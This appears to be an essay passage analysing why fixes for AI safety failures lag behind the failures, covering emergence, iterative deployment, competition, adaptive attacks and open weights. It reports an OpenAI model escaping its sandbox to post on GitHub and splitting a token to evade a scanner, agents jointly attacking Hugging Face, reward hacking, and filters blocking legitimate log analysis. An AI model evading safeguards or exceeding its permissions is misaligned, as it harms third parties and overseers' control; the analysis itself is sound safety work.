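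Measured from the report of a flaw rather than from first use, as software patches are, first fixes for AI systems are not obviously slower than software patches. The AI cases fall on both sides of the usual range for software. OpenAI took about eight months to make its first fix for the image-link leak after Rehberger reported it, and Microsoft took about two months for a similar leak in Bing. Perplexity's first repair to Comet took less than 18 days.

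The software medians leave out flaws that nobody has fixed, the same omission that made the 115-day figure for durable fixes misleading. Software makers fixed 93% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported between 2019 and 2021, but the share is between 5% and 26% when finders send reports in bulk to outside maintainers, who are often volunteers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) looked at how soon projects built on language models adopt safe versions of the software they rely on. Its survival curve flattens at around 100 days, so projects that haven't updated by then tend to stay exposed.

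Durability looks like the bigger difference between software and AI fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely, while ten of the thirteen AI episodes have no established durable fix. But these figures use different standards. A software patch succeeds if it removes one flaw, even if the same program has others like it, whereas the AI fixes had to stop a whole class of failure, including new attacks. Programmers took decades to get SQL injection under control as a class, and several partial AI fixes, such as the patches for the image-link leak, would count as complete by the software standard.

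Service failures allow a closer comparison between AI and ordinary software, though most do not involve safety. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compared cloud service incidents that involved generative AI with those that did not. The generative AI incidents took about 72% longer to resolve on average (1.12 time units, against 0.65). The study does not define the time unit, and it describes the AI services as at an early stage of development.

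Software makers also have to get a finished patch onto other people's machines. In large organisations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the computers that need it. A company that runs its own model avoids this step, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o, but the maker of an open-weight model faces it too.

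## Why do fixes tend to follow failures?

Some fixes have to follow failures because developers can't repair a fault that nobody has found. That doesn't explain why known faults stayed open for months, or why one developer had a safeguard that another lacked. Five common explanations each predict something different about the record of failures and fixes.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
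|---|---|
| Nobody can study some failures until the ability exists | Work on older models misses them, and fixes need new methods |
| Developers release early in order to learn | Limited first access, close monitoring, and failures that tests could not have found |
| Competition and small budgets cut safety work short | Known safeguards missing at launch, especially where outsiders bear the harm |
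| Attackers adapt | Fixes for accidental faults last longer than fixes for attacks |
| Nobody can recall open-weight copies | Faults persist in downloaded copies after developers repair their own services |

### Abilities that appear without warning

Developers can't prepare safeguards for abilities they can't predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that results from small models fail to predict it. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected a flaw in the design. But Google later beat chance with PaLM, which has the same general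 design and is about three times as large.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, and the test counts only answers in which all $L$ digits are right. If the digits are independent,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

When $p$, the chance of getting each digit right, rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, accuracy on five-digit answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. With partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

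Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the probability a model gives to the right answer can improve while its score stays near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the score would jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this probability is the wrong measure for multiple-choice questions, which should test whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps when they are scored differently.

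In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) say they think both camps are partly wrong. They trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, and the groups stayed apart even under a smooth measure. The share of models that learned the skill rose mostly gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model of each size sees a sudden jump when a model first learns the skill.

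Chance also affects when a skill appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten copies of each of five small models. The copies abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence, but at different times, and some copies of the smaller models never did.

This makes early warning less reliable. If a dangerous skill appears in 30% of training runs at some small size, a developer who trains one test model of that size has a 70% chance of seeing no sign of it. Three more runs would cut that to 24%, but repeated runs are too expensive at commercial scale. The evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, so it may not apply to them. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice for judging danger, because an attack that needs five steps fails if any one of them does. A smooth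 measure may help developers forecast a danger that can still appear suddenly.

Developers expected most of the capability jumps in this record, though. OpenAI chose to launch plugins and fine-tuning, and Anthropic chose to sell longer inputs. They may not have foreseen the failures, but some were foreseeable. Willison had named prompt injection six months before OpenAI announced plugins.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

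AI companies often argue that safety research depends on progress in capabilities. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, says the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If such work generally needs the newest models, fixes will tend to come late.

An analysis from 2026 checked this claim against 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how much each one's main result depended on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Of the 477 it could score, only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model, 157 (33%) benefited from stronger models but could establish their main result on weaker ones, and 307 (64%) used weaker models or none. Among the most-cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model.

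These scores are shaky. The analyst labelled only ten items by hand, and Sol's scores matched five of those labels. None of the ten was in the frontier group, so nobody has checked the classifier on the category that matters most. In a sample of 100 items, wording the instructions to favour frontier dependence raised that group's share from 0% to 5%. The list also came from reviews of published work, so it omits unpublished research inside the companies, where dependence is probably highest.

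A bigger difficulty is that the models that count as "frontier" change over time. A model that is two years behind the best may have been the best when it came out. Researchers can now demonstrate many-shot jailbreaking on an old model, but they couldn't have done so when models accepted only 4,000 tokens. The analysis therefore weakens the claim that safety researchers must work with the newest models, but it doesn't show whether they can study a failure before any model has the ability that makes it possible.

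Researchers can't study some safety problems with existing models, so methods for fixing them come late. Examples include the risks from long inputs and from thousands of cooperating agents that can discover new software flaws. But if most safety research can use existing models, developers could do much more of it before the next jump.

### Releasing models in order to learn

OpenAI also defends releasing systems before it knows everything that might go wrong. It releases a system, watches how people use it and improves the safeguards for the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It argued in 2023 that society should gain experience with weaker systems first, to reduce the risk of having "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, adds that AI advances continuously, so people can learn from each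 system how to make the next one safe.

Critics question both the approach's premise and its consequences. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said that it works best when releases are frequent and differ little, but that OpenAI's may differ a lot (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that the public may be exposed to harmful abilities before the company has fully dealt with them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worried that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of danger before holding anything back.

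OpenAI's best example, from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involves its own staff's limited use of a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published them on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

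Existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and retrained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only minor incidents.

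That is real learning, but the episode also shows its limits. OpenAI quickly removed the GitHub post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest used the method. The leak was harmless, but if the post had described a weapon, removing it would have been too late. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day staff linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which had also begun as internal testing.

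Trial and error only works if people survive the errors and notice them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all machine learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any mistake. It proposes a learner that asks a human mentor for help instead of trying dangerous actions. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is to restrict a model and have people supervise it until there is evidence that it is safe.

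*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, focuses on errors that people don't notice. One example is leaded petrol, whose harm took decades to show and would not have appeared in any short test. In another, a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, and the programmers stop reporting errors. The essay argues that training on human approval works the same way, fixing some problems and hiding the rest. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had much the same effect in a small run. One commenter replied that the essay treats trial and error as either working or failing, when a method that hides some problems may still fix enough of them.

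OpenAI said in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then change its plans for continuous deployment. Continuous deployment explains delays where tests could not have found the failure and the developer was watching for it. It doesn't explain GPT-4o's flattery very well, because OpenAI had warning signs before the launch.

### Competition and budgets

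There is little public information about how much AI companies spend on safety, so the evidence that they spend too little comes largely from former employees. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on the long-term risks of AI, left in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, said nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

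These accounts suggest that safety teams sometimes failed to get resources that went to other work. They cover one company up to 2024 and come from people who mostly disagreed with its direction. Leike's team also worked on AI far more capable than people, so giving the team more computing power would probably not have fixed the image-link leak.

OpenAI's own rules provide direct evidence of competitive pressure. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company allowed itself to change its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

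To see why a company might want that option, suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another month on safeguards. The table gives the developer's cost in invented units.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits too |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 | 30 |
| Wait a month | 40 | 10 |

Releasing now costs 30 in expected lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. Waiting costs 40 if customers go to the rival, but only 10 if the rival waits too. Each developer would therefore wait if it could rely on the other to do so, and release if it couldn't.

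Customers and courts can discourage early release by punishing unsafe products. If they raised the cost of releasing now from 30 to 50, the developer would wait whatever its rival did. But the 30 includes only the harm that the developer pays for. A user who dislikes flattery can complain or leave, whereas someone harmed by another person's use of a model may never have been a customer. Customers may even prefer weaker safeguards if stronger ones block legitimate work.

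By this reasoning, developers should be quickest to fix faults that their users can see. Microsoft and OpenAI did act within days on Bing's hostility and GPT-4o's flattery, while OpenAI left the image-link leak, which users couldn't see, open for months. But Microsoft fixed a similar leak much sooner under much the same competition. Anthropic put biology classifiers on Claude Opus 4 before release, even though they mainly protect people who aren't customers. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to explain as a simple race, though OpenAI had less to lose because it already had a strong model on sale.

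Competition is the most plausible explanation for a lag in deployment when a company knows what to do but doesn't leave time for it. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training tasks in 2026 looks like such a case, although the public evidence doesn't show how much of the haste was due to competition. OpenAI's failure to monitor its July hacking tests may have a simpler explanation, since the company had judged other work riskier.

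FAR.AI found weaknesses in Grok and Gemini that other developers already defended against. Differing priorities are a more likely cause of this gap than pressure alone, since every developer faces that pressure. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that robustness depends mostly on effort.

### Attackers choose where to push

A defender has to stop every kind of attack, but an attacker needs only one that works. Developers respond by adding layers, so that an attack has to get through all of them. If layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of attacks, and the layers fail independently, the share that gets through $n$ layers is

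$$m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n$$

Three layers of defence that each miss 10% of attacks would let through 0.1% if their misses were independent, but if the same attacks fool all three, 10% still get through. Attackers look for these shared weaknesses, so a defence that does well against a fixed list of attacks can do badly against someone who studies it.

If this explanation is right, fixes should last longer when nobody is trying to defeat them. The three fixes that plausibly lasted, for flattery, Bing's long conversations and toxic text, did not have to withstand a determined attacker. Seven of the other ten dated episodes involve jailbreaks, prompt injection or another deliberate way round a safeguard. These results fit the explanation, but three successes are too few to establish the pattern.

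Reward hacking needs no outside attacker, and it has still been hard to fix, because the training process itself does the searching for loopholes.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders more than attackers. When Hugging Face began analysing a break-in to its systems, it sent logs of the attack to commercial models, but their filters blocked the logs as dangerous. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. The company, quoted by Willison, complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which were running without the classifiers that OpenAI applies to customers.

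Adaptive attacks are the best explanation for why methods for defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection lag, but they are a poor excuse for leaving out a known defence or for giving an agent that reads strangers' email permissions it doesn't need.

### Open weights and the adaptation buffer

A fix released after an open-weight model fails may never reach the people using the model. The developer may not hear of the failure either, because people can run these models where nobody monitors them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The best safeguards therefore have to be in place before the model is released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering dangerous material out of the training data among the most durable safeguards, because later training can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. But users can still supply the missing information,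 for instance by connecting the model to a search tool.

This matters more for what happens after a developer adds safeguards to a new ability. It doesn't explain the thirteen dated episodes, which all involve models that companies ran on their own servers or controlled. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive while matching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Restricting access to that ability indefinitely would require increasing surveillance and become less effective over time.

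Toner proposes using the time before the ability spreads, the adaptation buffer, to prepare. If defenders can clearly foresee a dangerous ability at time $t_f$, it becomes widely available at time $t_s$, and preparing takes a time $D$, society is exposed without adequate defences for

$$\max\big(0,\; D-(t_s-t_f)\big)$$

Defenders can shorten this lag by forecasting abilities earlier, delaying their spread or preparing faster. Toner's suggestions include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges governments to reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread, as well as trying to control its spread.

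The buffer before open-weight models catch up may be short. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says closed models' general lead has stayed at about six months for several years, so people disagree about whether it is shrinking.

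Fixing software can take longer than open-weight models take to catch up. Writing a patch and installing it across a large organisation can together take nine months or more, which would leave many computers exposed for roughly two to six months after these models caught up. This estimate is crude, because organisations can install urgent patches sooner and defenders can start before a model's release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also warns that the gap between release dates does not measure how long attackers need to find a substitute or how long defenders need to put protection in place.

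Defenders may also have too few people to use the time. LWN, a news site about the Linux operating system, reports that a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had more than 500 potentially exploitable crashes in Linux's core waiting for review. Someone has to confirm each one before Linux's maintainers can write and check a fix.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, particularly if several dangers arrive at once. She also limits the argument to people misusing AI. An AI system that escapes human control could do harm while only its developer has it, before the buffer for the rest of society begins.

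### Three older accounts

The sociologist William Ogburn described a similar delay in *Social Change* (1922). He used the term "cultural lag" for the time between a change in technology and the changes in law and custom that it requires. One of his examples was factory machinery, which injured American workers for decades before most states passed laws to compensate them.

Ogburn's term "cultural lag" describes late fixes in AI but does little to explain them. It would apply equally well to a fix that took three days and one that took three years. It does draw attention to schools, courts and hospitals, which may adapt long after a company has fixed its model.

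David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, offered a fuller explanation in 1980. He wrote that early in a technology's development, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which quotes him, notes that he didn't think this dilemma was insurmountable.

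The AI record only partly supports Collingridge's prediction. A company that runs its own model can change it for every user, however many there are, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. In some cases, such as prompt injection, the need for change was also visible early. His account better fits open-weight models and browser agents, whose ability to act on what they read makes them both useful and dangerous.

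The "pacing problem", a term associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant, concerns law specifically. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) attributes the problem partly to companies knowing more about their products than regulators do, paying better salaries and lobbying. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about robots, divides the delay into the time public institutions need to observe an effect, interpret it and respond.

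That breakdown helps locate the delay in cases like Grok's image editing. Journalists and researchers made the harm visible within days, so the long delay at Ofcom came after the observing stage. But the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 in three days, using powers it already had, so public bodies aren't always slower than companies. The pacing problem also can't explain why developers were late to fix models they knew better than anyone else.

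### Barak's more hopeful reading

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, plots his intuitions rather than data, which is why he calls the graphs "fake". He thinks that more capable models have also become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what their developers intend. But he thinks this improvement hasn't kept up with the growing stakes, and he lists reward hacking, dishonesty and resistance to attack as unsolved.

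He was hopeful mainly because developers had kept improving alignment even though people could no longer reliably check everything advanced models do, partly by using models to monitor other models. He thought this was possible because models showed no very significant scheming or collusion. He warned that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

That condition faced a serious test in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task. The attack does not refute Barak's argument, because the monitors were switched off and nothing in the public record shows a monitoring model siding with the agents. OpenAI has since relied more on models to monitor other models, while the UK AI Security Institute has found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

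Barak doesn't expect AI to solve the problem unaided. He thinks progress will take many rounds of experiments, and that developers can't wait for AI to do the work because they will keep using models for riskier tasks in the meantime. He considers society's lack of preparation the worst news and arguably the best case for a pause in AI development, but he thinks a pause is infeasible and isn't confident that governments would use the time well. Individual companies have since briefly paused some of their training, which is much easier than the general pause he had in mind.
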